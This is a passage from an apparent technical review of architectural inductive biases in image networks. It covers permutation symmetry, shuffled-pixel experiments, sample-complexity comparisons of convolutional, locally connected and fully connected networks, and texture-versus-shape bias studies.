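| Any permutation | Adam, AdaGrad | Independent, identically distributed | Any L_p norm |
| Any change of signs | Adam, AdaGrad | Symmetric around zero | Any L_p norm |
| Any invertible linear map | Newton's method | All zero | None |

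The weaker permutation symmetry still increases the number of training examples a learner needs. Li and colleagues show this with images made of d pixels arranged in a ring. Each image has two white pixels on a black background. In one class the white pixels are neighbours, and in the other one black pixel separates them. Any permutation-equivariant learner needs at least d/10 examples to get its error below 1/4.

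If a new image has white pixels at positions 5 and 6, swapping pixels 6 and 7 moves the second white pixel to position 7 and changes the class. If no training image has a white pixel nearby, the swap leaves the training set unchanged, so the learner must treat both images alike. Each training image prevents this at five positions at most, so with d/10 training images the problem remains at half or more of the d positions.

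A convolutional network with a two-pixel filter (w₁, w₂) can square the filter's responses and add them up. The total is 2w₁² + 2w₂² when the white pixels are apart and 2w₁² + 2w₂² + 2w₁w₂ when they are neighbours, wherever they are on the ring. One training image from each class is therefore enough to place the boundary. Eight random images have a more than 99% chance of including both classes, whatever d is.

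### Shuffled photographs

Shuffling the pixels of real images is a direct test of permutation symmetry. In *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, Ivan (2019) applied one fixed permutation to all training and test images in three data sets, including Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing. The convolutional network resembled VGG-16, and the MLP consisted of its final fully connected layers. Ivan trained both networks with Adam, without adding altered copies of the training images (augmentation). The table gives peak test accuracy.

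| Data set | CNN, original | CNN, shuffled | MLP, original | MLP, shuffled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.3% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 57.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

Shuffling the pixels hardly changed the MLP's overall accuracy, as the theory predicts. Its accuracy on individual CIFAR-10 classes changed by up to 6.9 percentage points, which is compatible with the symmetry holding only on average over random initialisations. The convolutional network lost 31.6 points on CIFAR-10 and fell slightly below the MLP on all three data sets. Its accuracy was still far above the 10% expected from guessing, partly because every photograph was shuffled in the same way, so images of the same class still resembled one another.

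Ivan also tried milder shuffles of CIFAR-10. Cutting each photograph into 16 square patches of 8 by 8 pixels and rearranging them reduced the convolutional network's accuracy considerably, although more than half of the 3 by 3 neighbourhoods stayed intact, so the network probably also relied on the larger layout of the image. Swapping pixels only with others nearby lowered accuracy as well, and it fell quickly as the allowed distance grew.

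Convolutional networks can do at least as well as MLPs on shuffled photographs. When Ivan replaced the convolutional layers with two layers whose 4 by 4 filters read pixels spaced four apart, the network reached 62% accuracy. *Kaleidoscope* (2020) later recovered most of the lost accuracy by putting a trainable layer in front of a convolutional network to learn the permutation and undo it. This reached 93.6% on permuted CIFAR-10, compared with 84.4% for the best method that did not learn the permutation and 94.9% for ResNet-18 on the original photographs.

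The shuffle therefore hid the arrangement without destroying it. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, and those similarities remain after the pixels move, so the data still contain clues about which pixels were originally close together. An MLP has access to the same clues in original and shuffled images, but it has no information about the arrangement before training starts.

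The layer in *Kaleidoscope* represents a restricted family of structured matrices. Unstructured matrices did not learn the pixel permutation effectively. This fits the theory, since a network that begins with an ordinary fully connected layer should do equally well on shuffled and original photographs, and so cannot benefit from restoring the pixel order.

### CIFAR-10 with its directions reversed

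Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tried a rotation that is not a shuffle. They wrote each CIFAR-10 photograph as a combination of a network's NADs, reversed the order of the coefficients and turned the result back into an image:

x′ = U flip(Uᵀx)

The columns of U are the NADs, ordered from most to least preferred. The operation swaps the photograph's components along the first and last NADs. Applying it again restores the photograph, so no information is lost.

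The researchers trained several convolutional networks on the original and the flipped images with the same settings. Training error was close to zero on both, but test accuracy was significantly lower on the flipped images, much as it had been on D(v) when v was a late NAD.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues take this as evidence that the biases of convolutional networks match the useful features of photographs. That seems right, but the experiment can't show that the order of the NADs is responsible for the result, because the flip also scrambles the photographs' local structure, which would hurt a convolutional network anyway. Comparing the flip with a rotation that mixes pixels just as thoroughly but keeps useful features along early NADs would help separate the two effects.

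The networks were trained with SGD, momentum and weight decay, which acts like an L2 penalty. With these settings, an MLP with a Gaussian-initialised first layer would be orthogonally equivariant, so its expected accuracy would be the same on both versions.

### The same symmetry on D(v)

In D(v), the noise has the same strength in every direction perpendicular to v, so rotating all the images by R produces the data set D(Rv). For an orthogonally equivariant learner, broad bands and a checkerboard are therefore the same task in different coordinates, and it has the same expected accuracy on these and every other pattern.

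Symmetry guarantees equal scores but doesn't determine how high they are. The number of examples a learner needs depends on how many different rules the rotations produce. On D(v), each rule is a single direction, which takes 1,023 numbers to specify in an image of 1,024 pixels, and the MLP had 10,000 training images. For the comparison of energies in an image of the same size, each rotated rule in the proof takes 130,816 numbers to specify. The MLP has no advance knowledge of the pixel grid in either case, but on D(v) it has enough images to learn the rule without that knowledge.

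A convolutional network can have this symmetry too. Li and colleagues note that any learner becomes equivariant if its user applies one random rotation to all the images before training. On D(v), this amounts to choosing v at random, which had evened out the convolutional networks' scores. On photographs, it would remove the advantage these networks get from using information about which pixels are neighbours.

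## How much locality and weight sharing each save

A CNN differs from an MLP in both locality and weight sharing. A locally connected network (LCN) has locality without sharing, so comparing it with an MLP isolates locality, and comparing it with a CNN isolates sharing. When a pattern can appear in any of k places, each property can cut the number of training images needed by a factor of up to about k. On other tasks, sharing doesn't reduce this number, or even lowers accuracy for a while.

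### A pattern that can appear in any patch

Lahoti and colleagues derived both savings for their task with a moving pattern, in which each image has k patches of d pixels. For a random patch i and a random label y = ±1,

patch i = y w* + noise, all other patches = noise

The pattern w* is unknown, has unit length and is the same in every image. Every pixel has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. This noise also affects the pattern itself, whereas the noise in D(v) did not affect the informative direction.

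All three networks have one hidden layer of k units and sum the units' outputs. The function φ_b sets weak responses to zero, like the noise-suppressing filters of Karp and colleagues. In the table, x_i is patch i and x is the whole image. The bounds omit constant and logarithmic factors.

| Network | Output | Filter weights | Training images needed | For k = 16, d = 64 |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| CNN | Σ_i φ_b(w·x_i) | d | at most σ²(k + d) | 80σ² |
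| LCN | Σ_i φ_b(w_i·x_i) | kd | σ²kd to σ²k(k + d) | 1,024σ² to 1,280σ² |
| MLP | Σ_i φ_b(w_i·x) | k²d | at least σ²k²d | 16,384σ² |

The last column is for a 32 by 32 pixel image cut into 16 patches of 8 by 8 pixels. Weight sharing saves a factor of 13 to 16 there, and locality saves a further factor at least about as large.

The lower bound for the MLP holds for any orthogonally equivariant training method, while the LCN's lower bound assumes a smaller symmetry of the same kind. Lahoti and colleagues proved the upper bounds for a version of gradient descent that respects each network's own symmetry, so the gap does not come from training the convolutional network with a cleverer method.

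### Where the factors of k come from

The bounds follow from how hard it is to recover a pattern from noisy copies. Averaging m copies of a pattern with D pixels leaves an error of length about σ√(D/m). The pattern has length 1, so a good estimate needs on the order of σ²D copies.

The MLP has to learn k templates, where template i contains w* in patch i and zeros everywhere else. It doesn't know in advance where the zeros are, so it has to learn each template over all kd pixels, which takes about σ²kd images with the pattern in that patch. Only one image in k has the pattern in a given patch, so the MLP needs about σ²k²d images in total.

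In a locally connected network (LCN), filter i takes only patch i as input, so it has d weights to learn instead of kd. It still learns nothing from images where the pattern is in another patch. The total number of images needed falls to σ²kd.

Every image shows the CNN's single filter the same pattern, wherever the pattern is. By this reasoning σ²d images should be enough.

The bound for the CNN is σ²(k + d) because its filter cannot at first separate the patch containing the pattern from the empty ones. Lahoti and colleagues analysed a training method with two large steps. In the first, the filter learns from all k patches, so it picks up their noise along with the pattern. With σ²(k + d) images, its overlap with w* is then roughly √((k + d)/(kd)), or 0.28 in the example, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is enough for the threshold to silence the empty patches, so in the second step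 the filter learns almost entirely from the patches that contain the pattern, and its overlap rises above 0.96. Lahoti and colleagues attribute the extra k to their analysis of gradient descent, though they think training that way may really require the additional images.

The MLP's lower bound holds even if the learner is told which patch contains the pattern in each training image and is given all the templates except one. Each known template rules out only one direction, so the last template can still lie anywhere in a space of kd − k + 1 dimensions, or 1,009 in the example.

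Without noise, weight sharing still saves examples but locality does not. An LCN can learn a patch's filter from one image with the pattern in that patch. With 16 patches, it needs about 61 random images to get the error below 1%, by the same calculation as for images with one bright or dark pixel. The template learner does just as well, even though it takes every pixel as input, because there is no irrelevant noise for locality to keep out of the filters. The CNN needs only one image, because weight sharing makes it unnecessary to see the pattern in every patch.

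### How literally to take the numbers

The figures 80, 1,024 and 16,384 are relative sample sizes. The theorems assume σ is at most about 1/√k, again ignoring logarithms. With σ = 1/4, the products in the table become 5 for the CNN, 64 to 80 for the LCN and 1,024 for the MLP.

The LCN proof sets σ no higher than 1/(100√(k ln³(kd))), which is 0.00014 in the example. At that noise level, every product in the table is far below one image. The LCN guarantee also has a fixed minimum of 80k ln(kd) images, or about 8,900. So the theorems describe how the number of images needed grows as k and d become very large, but they don't give a useful count for a 32 by 32 image.

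Experiments on small images fill part of this gap. Lahoti and colleagues trained all three networks with k and d set to 10 or 20, on up to 500 images, and tuned the learning rates for each. The LCN needed 10 to 20 times as many images as the CNN to reach a similar test error, which agrees well with the factor of 10 to 20 that the bounds suggest for k = d = 20.

They also searched for the smallest training set that brought the loss within 0.03 of the best possible value. The number of samples the CNN needed grew in proportion to k when d was fixed, and in proportion to d when k was fixed. The number the LCN needed grew in proportion to d, and at a rate between k and k² as k increased. This search required too much computation for the MLP, so the evidence for its factor of k² comes from the proof and from extrapolated error curves.

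### A larger gap on an artificial task

Wang and Wu (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of the Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks*, had already separated the three architectures on a different task. The pixels are independent Gaussians, grouped into neighbouring pairs within each half of the image. The target sums the differences of squares, x₂ᵢ² − x₂ᵢ₊₁², over the pairs in each half, then multiplies the two sums.

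They proved that for images with n pixels, the MLP needs at least on the order of n² examples, the LCN about n, and the CNN about log² n. Ignoring constant factors, that is about a million, 1,024 and 48 examples for a 32 by 32 image.

A shared filter can compute the same difference of squares for every pair. A locally connected network has to learn separately for each pair which pixel counts as positive, so the number of training examples it needs grows with the number of pairs. Lahoti and colleagues explain that the MLP's lower bound comes from rules that link the two halves through an arbitrary rotation matrix. The number of free entries in such a matrix is proportional to n², much as in the comparison of energies by Li and colleagues.

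Lahoti and colleagues also point out that Wang and Wu's upper bounds assume a learner that finds the best fit, without specifying how. Gradient descent might need more examples, which could change the gap between the architectures.

### When the pattern always stays in one place

Weight sharing transfers what a network learns at one position to other positions, which doesn't help if the informative pattern never moves. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2020) studies such a case. The input is a string of n bits, each +1 or −1, and the label depends on k consecutive bits at a fixed but unknown place. The result concerns training time and network size, unlike the earlier results, which concern the number of examples.

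A CNN with enough random filters already contains a detector for each of the 2^k possible patterns of k bits. Its output layer has separate weights for each position, so it can select the right detectors in the right place. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that gradient descent finds such a solution in time polynomial in n and 2^k, which is polynomial in n if k grows like log n. The central step of the proof doesn't depend on the filters being shared, so the same result holds for an LCN.

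The label for the MLP is the product of the k bits. An MLP's initial weights treat all inputs alike, so a product of k neighbouring bits is as hard for it to learn as a product of k bits scattered over the string. There are a huge number of possible sets of k bits, and their products are uncorrelated with one another. Any one hidden unit can therefore respond to only a few of these products, and the gradient towards a particular one is tiny. For n = 1,024 and k = 10, the average squared gradient of a first-layer weight is at most about 3 × 10⁻²².

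An MLP of polynomial size therefore barely moves from its starting point, although the theorem bounds only the gradient at that point. Lahoti and colleagues note that the conclusion depends on computers having finite precision, and that the argument gives no lower bound on the number of examples needed.

A search over architectures also could not help a learner that did not know the order of the bits. The task would then amount to finding k relevant bits among n, and nobody knew a polynomial-time method for this when k grows like log n. Unlike the pixels of shuffled photographs, random bits contain no information about their original order.

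Malach and Shalev-Shwartz tested the idea on rows of handwritten digits from MNIST. The label was the parity of the three middle digits, and each filter of the CNN and LCN covered three digits. Both did well on rows of every length, but the MLP fell to chance on rows of 19 digits. The LCN clearly beat the CNN. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz did not explain why, but one possible reason is that the CNN's shared filters also had to respond to irrelevant digits elsewhere in the row.

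When the label depended on the first, middle and last digits instead, the MLP did much better than the other two on short rows, but all three did poorly on long ones. Locality helps only if the pixels to be combined are close together, at least in a network with a single hidden layer.

### An exact speed-up from sharing

Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, replaced bounds with an exact description of training. They used a teacher-student model, in which a fixed network, the teacher, produces the labels and another, the student, learns to reproduce them. An input has P positions, each with D features. The teacher is a small convolutional network:

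f*(x) = Σ_p g(λ_p)

Here λ_p is the response of the teacher's filter to the k_t consecutive positions starting at p, and g is a smooth S-shaped function. Positions wrap around at the ends. The student is a CNN or an LCN whose filters cover k_s positions, with k_s at least k_t. Stochastic gradient descent trains it on each example only once, so the number of steps equals the number of examples.

Mori and Weber let D grow while keeping P fixed. This resembles the later layers of a convolutional network, which have many feature maps but few positions. In this limit, the error depends only on the overlaps among the student's filters and between those filters and the teacher's. These overlaps follow a closed set of differential equations, which simulations with D = 1,000 already matched well.

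If the positions are uncorrelated, the LCN goes through exactly the same sequence of errors as the CNN but takes P times as many steps, because the CNN's filter receives gradient contributions from all P positions in every example, while each LCN filter receives only one. The factor remains exact even at large learning rates, where the randomness of individual examples affects training. That randomness is also P times as strong for the shared filter, since contributions from uncorrelated positions do not reinforce one another.

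The result agrees with the factor of about k that Lahoti and colleagues found, although every position contributes to every label here, while only one patch was informative in their task. Mori and Weber also cite a related result from *Symmetry-aware feature learning* (Waber, Piccolo and colleagues, 2026), for a model in which the filter extends over all patches and the number of patches grows polynomially with the size of the input. Weight sharing again reduces the number of examples needed by a factor equal to the number of patches, and data augmentation gives the same reduction.

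### The cost of filters that are too wide

Mori and Weber studied locality by giving the CNN student wider filters than the teacher's. To learn the teacher, the student needed a number of examples proportional to D when their filters were the same width, and proportional to D log D when the student's were wider.

The extra factor arises because the teacher's narrow filter fits inside the student's wider one in k_s − k_t + 1 places, each of which reproduces the teacher perfectly. At first, the student's filter overlaps about equally with all these placements. Training then gets stuck at a compromise that treats the left and right ends of the filter alike, and the error plateaus.

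Only the small asymmetry in the random starting weights, of order 1/√D, can break the tie. This asymmetry grows as e^(κα)/√D, where α is the number of examples divided by D and κ is a constant. The student escapes when it reaches about 1, at α ≈ ln D/(2κ), or about D ln D/(2κ) examples. Mori and Weber found the D log D rule by solving their equations numerically and did not prove it.

The penalty is mild, since going from D = 1,000 to D = 1,000,000 only doubles ln D. This is consistent with the much larger saving from locality in the patch task, because the two comparisons differ. Unlike an MLP, the student with wide filters still shares its weights and has the arrangement of positions built in. P also stays fixed as D grows, so any effect that depends only on the filter width is absorbed into the constants.

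### When sharing hurts

The speed-up is no longer exact when the positions are correlated. Mori and Weber gave every pair of positions the same correlation c. With four positions, c = 0.5, equal learning rates and no label noise, the LCN reduced its error faster than the CNN, even without adjusting for the LCN's larger number of weights.

The CNN has a larger error than the LCN even before training. An untrained CNN applies the same random filter at every position, so its errors at correlated positions tend to have the same sign and add up. The LCN's filters are independent, so its errors partly cancel. In the example with four positions, if the teacher's filter responses have a variance of 1, the initial error is 6.5 for the CNN and 4.6 for the LCN.

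The same effect returns late in training if the labels contain random errors. With a constant learning rate η, each noisy label keeps pushing the weights away from the solution, which leaves a permanent error. For small η and label noise of standard deviation s, this error is

CNN: (ηs²/π) · [ P/√(1 + 2T) + P(P − 1)c/√((1 + T)² − T²c²) ]

LCN: (ηs²/π) · P/√(1 + 2T)

where T is the variance of the teacher's filter responses. The second term for the CNN counts the pairs of different positions, whose mistakes now reinforce one another. With T = 1 and c = 0.5, the CNN's remaining error is 2.3 times the LCN's for four positions and 7.7 times for sixteen.

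Comparing the networks at equal learning rates is somewhat unfair, however. The remaining error is proportional to the learning rate η, so a network can reduce it by taking smaller steps, and a CNN can take smaller steps without learning too slowly because its filter gets more information from each example. Mori and Weber therefore also gave each network the constant learning rate that minimised its error at the end of a training run of a given length. The LCN then had the lower error in short runs with strong correlations, and the CNN had the lower error in long runs. The stronger the correlation, the longer the CNN needed to reach a lower error than the LCN. The order was the same for other numbers of positions, filter widths and noise levels.

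Weight sharing lowers accuracy at first, even though its assumption is correct here, since the teacher uses the same filter everywhere. This is the opposite of the usual expectation that a built-in assumption helps most when data are scarce. The result depends on training with a constant learning rate and using each example once. Mori and Weber suggest that changing the learning rate during training could reduce the error further, but they did not work out how this would affect the comparison.

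### Infinitely wide networks

In theories of very wide networks, locality helps generalisation more than weight sharing does. *Locality Defeats the Curse of Dimensionality in Convolutional Teacher-Student Scenarios* (Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2021) studied kernel regression, which predicts a label from the labels of similar training examples, with similarity measured by a kernel. Its kernels compared images patch by patch, as wide one-layer convolutional networks do, with or without weight sharing.

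The test error of such a learner falls roughly as n^(−β), where n is the number of training examples. Favero and colleagues found that the size of the learner's patches determines β, provided they are at least as large as the teacher's. The size of the whole image and weight sharing don't affect β. They derived this result with heuristic methods from physics and checked it numerically.

Suppose the exponent β is 1 divided by the number of pixels compared at once. With patches of nine pixels, halving the error takes 2⁹ = 512 times as many examples. With all 1,024 pixels of an image, it takes 2^1,024 times as many, which is infeasible. Sharing weights across 1,024 positions might reduce the number of examples by a factor of about 1,024, which is a large practical gain for nine-pixel patches but makes no real difference for whole images.

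The finding about β is compatible with the factors of k and P, because a saving by a constant factor shifts the learning curve without changing its slope. Mori and Weber cite work on other kernels in which building in a symmetry reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about the number of transformations in the symmetry. For translations, this is the number of positions.

In one setting, weight sharing has no effect. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*, studied networks with infinitely many filters per layer. Before training, when the weights are random, the outputs of such a network follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A Bayesian learner updates this distribution with the training labels, so its predictions depend only on the covariance between the outputs for each pair of images.

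Without pooling, the output layer has independent random weights for each position. In the covariance for images x and x′, the products of weights from different positions average to zero, leaving a sum of comparisons between x and x′ at the same position. The random filters at any single position have the same distribution whether or not other positions share them, so the CNN and the LCN have identical covariances and make identical predictions.

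Pooling changes this because it gives all positions the same output weight. The covariance then includes comparisons between different positions in x and x′. These comparisons contribute nothing if each position has its own random filters, but with shared filters, a pattern in the top left corner of one image counts as similar to the same pattern in the centre of another.

The networks of Lahoti and colleagues and of Mori and Weber combine weight sharing with a form of global pooling: they add up the responses from all positions with equal weight. This lets them apply what they learn from a label at one position to other positions. Without pooling, the equivalence between networks with and without weight sharing applies to Bayesian prediction in the infinite limit. Novak and colleagues found that finite convolutional networks trained with well-tuned stochastic gradient descent can do significantly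 better than infinite ones.

### From patches to photographs

Objects in photographs can take many more positions than the pattern in the patch task. The pattern always fills one of 16 non-overlapping patches, while an 8 by 8 object in a 32 by 32 photograph has 25 × 25 = 625 possible positions. If all positions were equally likely, each filter in an LCN with one filter per position would have the object at its position in only one image in 625. Weight sharing could then save far more than a factor of 16, although neighbouring positions overlap, so their filters might partly compensate for one another.

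Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, which reduces the saving from weight sharing. If a pattern appears in only m of the k patches, the locally connected network (LCN) has only m filters to learn, and sharing saves a factor of about m. In the rows of digits, m = 1, so sharing saves almost nothing. Centring has less effect on small features such as edges, because they occur all over a photograph.

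Mori and Weber's main results assume the same correlation between all positions, but in photographs the correlation fades with distance. A shared filter's mistakes would then reinforce one another mainly over short distances, so the penalty for sharing is probably smaller than it would be if all positions were equally correlated. Mori and Weber left this case for later work, although their equations allow for it.

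The models also leave out depth and repeated training on the same examples, both of which real image classifiers depend on. Lahoti and colleagues, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, and Mori and Weber all analysed networks with a single hidden layer, whereas a deep CNN can relate distant parts of an image by combining small features into larger ones. Mori and Weber's student networks train on each example only once, so their equations cannot describe a network that memorises a fixed training set, as ResNet-18 did on D(v).

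## Which feature a network uses when several would work

In the single-direction task D(v), only one pattern predicts the label, but photographs usually contain several features that do. A network could recognise an elephant by its outline, its wrinkled skin or the savannah behind it. A learning problem is underspecified when several rules fit the training data equally well. Held-out images from the same source cannot distinguish these rules, because all of them work there too. The rules give different answers only when a feature is missing or points to the wrong label, so researchers build test images in which that happens.

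### Two informative channels

The two-channel images of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues are a simple case, because either channel is enough to label every image. A linear rule that combines the two patterns, of sizes 1 and 0.5, can keep all images √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12, away from its boundary. Using only the first pattern gives a distance of 1, and using only the second gives 0.5. After training, the researchers set one channel to zero and measured how much accuracy the network lost.

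Removing either channel lowered the MLP's accuracy, so it used both. Its accuracy fell less when the first channel remained. Its decision boundary depended mostly on that channel's pattern, which was the stronger of the two, regardless of which neural anisotropy directions (NADs) the patterns followed.

ResNet-18 learned a rule close to the one with the widest margin when both patterns lay along early NADs. For many other pairs, it used only the channel whose pattern came earlier in its NAD ranking. LeNet also tended to rely on the channel with the earlier NAD, even when that channel had the weaker signal.

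### An easy channel next to photographs

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues then paired an easy feature with a hard one. They divided CIFAR-10 into two classes, one of aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer and the other of dogs, frogs, horses, ships and lorries. They added a fourth channel, drawn from D(v) and carrying the same label, to the three colour channels of each photograph. A network could solve the task with a flat boundary in the fourth channel, or it could learn to distinguish the two classes from the photographs themselves.

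The researchers trained an MLP, a LeNet and a ResNet-18 on 50,000 of these images, and all three reached a training loss close to zero. The MLP always used the fourth channel. LeNet and ResNet-18 used only the fourth channel when v was an early NAD. When v was a late NAD, they used only the photographs, although this gave them worse accuracy on new images. They did not seem able to combine the two sources.

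This result contradicts a common conjecture about neural networks, the simplicity bias. In one version, a network that can separate two classes with a flat boundary will do so before it learns anything more complicated. The MLP behaved that way, but the two convolutional networks did not use a flat boundary, even though one would have labelled every image correctly.

A defender of the conjecture could reply that simplicity depends on the architecture, and that a late NAD is not simple for ResNet-18. This isn't circular, because the NAD ranking comes from untrained networks. But then one can't judge simplicity from the shape of the boundary alone, and a theory that explains generalisation by a preference for simple solutions, such as Wilson's, would need a different measure of simplicity for each architecture.

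The experiment shows that exceptions exist, but it doesn't show that they are common. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues chose the noise levels (σ = 3 for the MLP and ResNet-18, σ = 1 for LeNet) to produce a clear switch between the two behaviours. With less noise in the fourth channel, the convolutional networks might have used that channel for more choices of v.

### A label hidden inside the photographs

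In an earlier experiment, from 2020, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues "poisoned" the CIFAR-10 training images by adding an easy feature, a pattern that revealed the class. They replaced an image's component along a chosen NAD in one colour channel with +0.05 or −0.05, depending on the class. The sign of one pattern can distinguish two classes, so ten classes need five patterns. Two neighbouring NADs in three colour channels provide six.

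They trained ResNet-18 on the poisoned images and tested it on images without the hidden pattern, so a network that had learned only the pattern would fail. Test accuracy was very low when the pattern was on the first NADs, but when it was on the last NADs, accuracy was almost as high as after training on unpoisoned images.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain this, like the results on D(v), by saying that the network uses early NADs before later ones. It would then learn the useful features that rank before the hidden pattern and ignore those that rank after it. This agrees with the later experiment, in which ResNet-18 ignored a fourth channel whose pattern lay along a late NAD.

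Low test accuracy may also have a second cause. Photographs vary by much more than 0.05 along broad patterns such as overall brightness. If a network has learned to react strongly to a difference of 0.05 along such a pattern, the natural variation in the test images could outweigh everything else the network has learned. The effect would be weaker along directions in which photographs hardly vary. One could separate the two causes by testing the network on photographs with the component set to zero instead of restored to its natural value.

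### Copying images after training on one

In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) studied an extreme case of underspecification. They trained networks to reproduce their input image, using a single training example, a handwritten 7 of 28 by 28 pixels. The identity function, which copies any image, fits this example, and so does a constant function, which outputs the same 7 for every input. Infinitely many other functions also fit, and a network's outputs for unseen images show which one it has learned.

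In a fully connected network with one linear layer, gradient descent changes the weights only in the direction of the training image, a 7, as in the linear rule fitted by least squares. After training, the network copies the part of a new image that lies in that direction and multiplies the rest by its random starting weights, so the output for an image unlike the 7 looks like white noise.

Deeper fully connected networks tend towards the constant function instead, and with ReLU units this starts at only three hidden layers. Depth has the same effect without ReLU units. A stack of linear layers can represent the same functions as one linear layer if no layer is too narrow, but gradient descent ends at a different function. Width matters less than depth. A linear network with one hidden layer and 3.2 million weights behaved more like the single layer than a linear network with three hidden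 layers and 2.5 million weights did.

After training on a single image of a 7, convolutional networks with up to five layers copied unseen images fairly accurately, apart from some errors at the borders. Counting equations helps explain how one example can be enough. A single 5 by 5 filter has 25 weights, and each of the 784 overlapping patches in the 7 gives one equation for them, because the correct output is the patch's central pixel. If 25 of the patches are linearly independent, copying is the only rule that fits. In the fully connected layer, each output pixel has 784 separate weights but only one equation, which is too few to determine them.

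The same count explains why wide filters do worse. A 29 by 29 filter has 841 weights, more than the number of patches, so the image no longer determines the weights. Zhang and colleagues found that the outputs of five-layer networks became blurrier as the filters grew. When the filters were large enough to cover the whole image, the networks tended towards a constant function. Adding more filters per layer did not have this effect, even when each middle layer had about 25 million weights.

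However, locality and weight sharing don't guarantee that a network learns to copy its input. Convolutional networks of intermediate depth behaved like edge detectors, and a 20-layer network turned every input into a 7. Random convolutions blur an image, and in an untrained 20-layer network its shape is no longer visible after about eight layers. Building a 7 from nothing may then be easier to learn than restoring the input. Because the network applies the same filters everywhere, it needs a cue for where to place the strokes. It apparently uses the effects of padding at the borders and grows the digit inwards from them.

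Training on more data, 60,000 digits, changed the outcome for a 20-layer convolutional network, which then copied clothes and abstract patterns reasonably well although it had never seen any. Fully connected networks with one and ten layers copied new digits but still failed on images that did not resemble digits. In the one-layer network, training does not change the random starting weights attached to border pixels that are blank in every digit.

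### Texture against shape

In photographs of objects, texture and shape usually point to the same label. Many researchers assumed that convolutional networks recognise objects by shape, combining edges into parts and parts into wholes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using 1,280 images in which texture and shape conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made the images with style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface appearance of another.

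People and networks assigned each picture to one of 16 categories. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people but 22.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Three older convolutional networks ranged from 17.2% (VGG-16) to 42.9% (AlexNet).

A network can often identify the objects in ImageNet photographs from texture alone. Geirhos and colleagues showed this with a modified ResNet-50 that can combine information only within patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are far too small to contain the outline of most objects. The correct class was among the network's five highest-ranked classes for 70.0% of the photographs.

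They then removed the useful textures by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting to make Stylized-ImageNet. The small-patch network reached 10.0% accuracy on this data set, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. Training ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet instead of ImageNet raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. The architecture was the same, so it does not force a network to prefer texture.

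### Data or architecture as the cause

An architecture might still bias a network towards texture without forcing the network to use it. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested this in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* by comparing how easily networks learn shape and texture. One of their data sets consisted of Navon figures, which are large letters made of many copies of a different small letter. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name either the large letter (the shape) or the small one (the texture).

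Both networks learned the shape at least as accurately as the texture, and AlexNet did so with fewer examples and less training. Hermann and colleagues conclude that texture bias comes from training on ImageNet, not from a built-in preference. But only one of the two letters predicted the label in each run, so the experiment does not measure which feature a network uses when both are available. How well a network learns each feature on its own is a clue to that choice.

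Standard practice also crops each training photograph to a random part, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, which often leaves the texture but removes the outline. Using the centre of each photograph instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Other changes to the training images had larger effects when combined. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
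|---|---:|---:|
| Standard, with random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Pixel noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes applied to more of the images | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The last network relied on shape more often than on texture. Its accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points on ordinary photographs but rose from 22.4% to 30.5% on drawings of the same classes. Texture is therefore a useful feature on ImageNet as long as the test photographs resemble the training ones.

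Architecture had smaller effects. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with local attention, which weights nearby positions by their content, lowered the shape bias only from 23.2% to 20.2%. All the networks in these comparisons process images through local operations, so the results provide little evidence about architectures without locality, such as MLPs.

Texture-biased networks also contain information about shape that they do not use. Hermann and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the last convolutional layer of AlexNet to identify the shapes in the conflicting images. It identified shape correctly 77.9% of the time, compared with 65.6% for texture. In ResNet-50, shape accuracy was 66.2% before global average pooling and lower after it. Part of the bias therefore arises in the final stages, where the network turns its features into a label.

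### The case for stronger built-in biases

Psychologists have long known that people, including young children learning new words, tend to group objects by shape. Some psychologists doubt that better training data alone will give networks the same tendency. In *Hiding a Plane with a Pixel* (2020), Gaurav Malhotra, Benjamin Evans and Jeffrey Bowers trained convolutional networks on images with added features, such as a noise-like mask or a single pixel, that predicted the category but that people would never use. The networks learned to classify by these features. Regularisation and more lifelike training did not produce a preference for shape.

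They argued that a network that learns everything from data will use whatever predicts the label, so designers should build in constraints from biological vision. When they gave the networks a first layer of fixed filters modelled on cells in the early visual cortex, the networks relied less on the artificial features.

Modelling a network on the brain is not enough to make it favour shape. Hermann and colleagues tested three CORnet networks, which are modelled on the primate visual system. Their shape biases were 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%, within the range of ordinary convolutional networks.

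*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision (2025)* instead trains networks on images that imitate the development of human eyesight, and reports that this makes them rely on shape. If so, the apparently built-in human bias towards shape could come partly from the order and quality of what children see. The paper measures shape bias using Geirhos and colleagues' images, in which shape and texture conflict, a test that other researchers have recently questioned.

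### Doubts about the test since 2025

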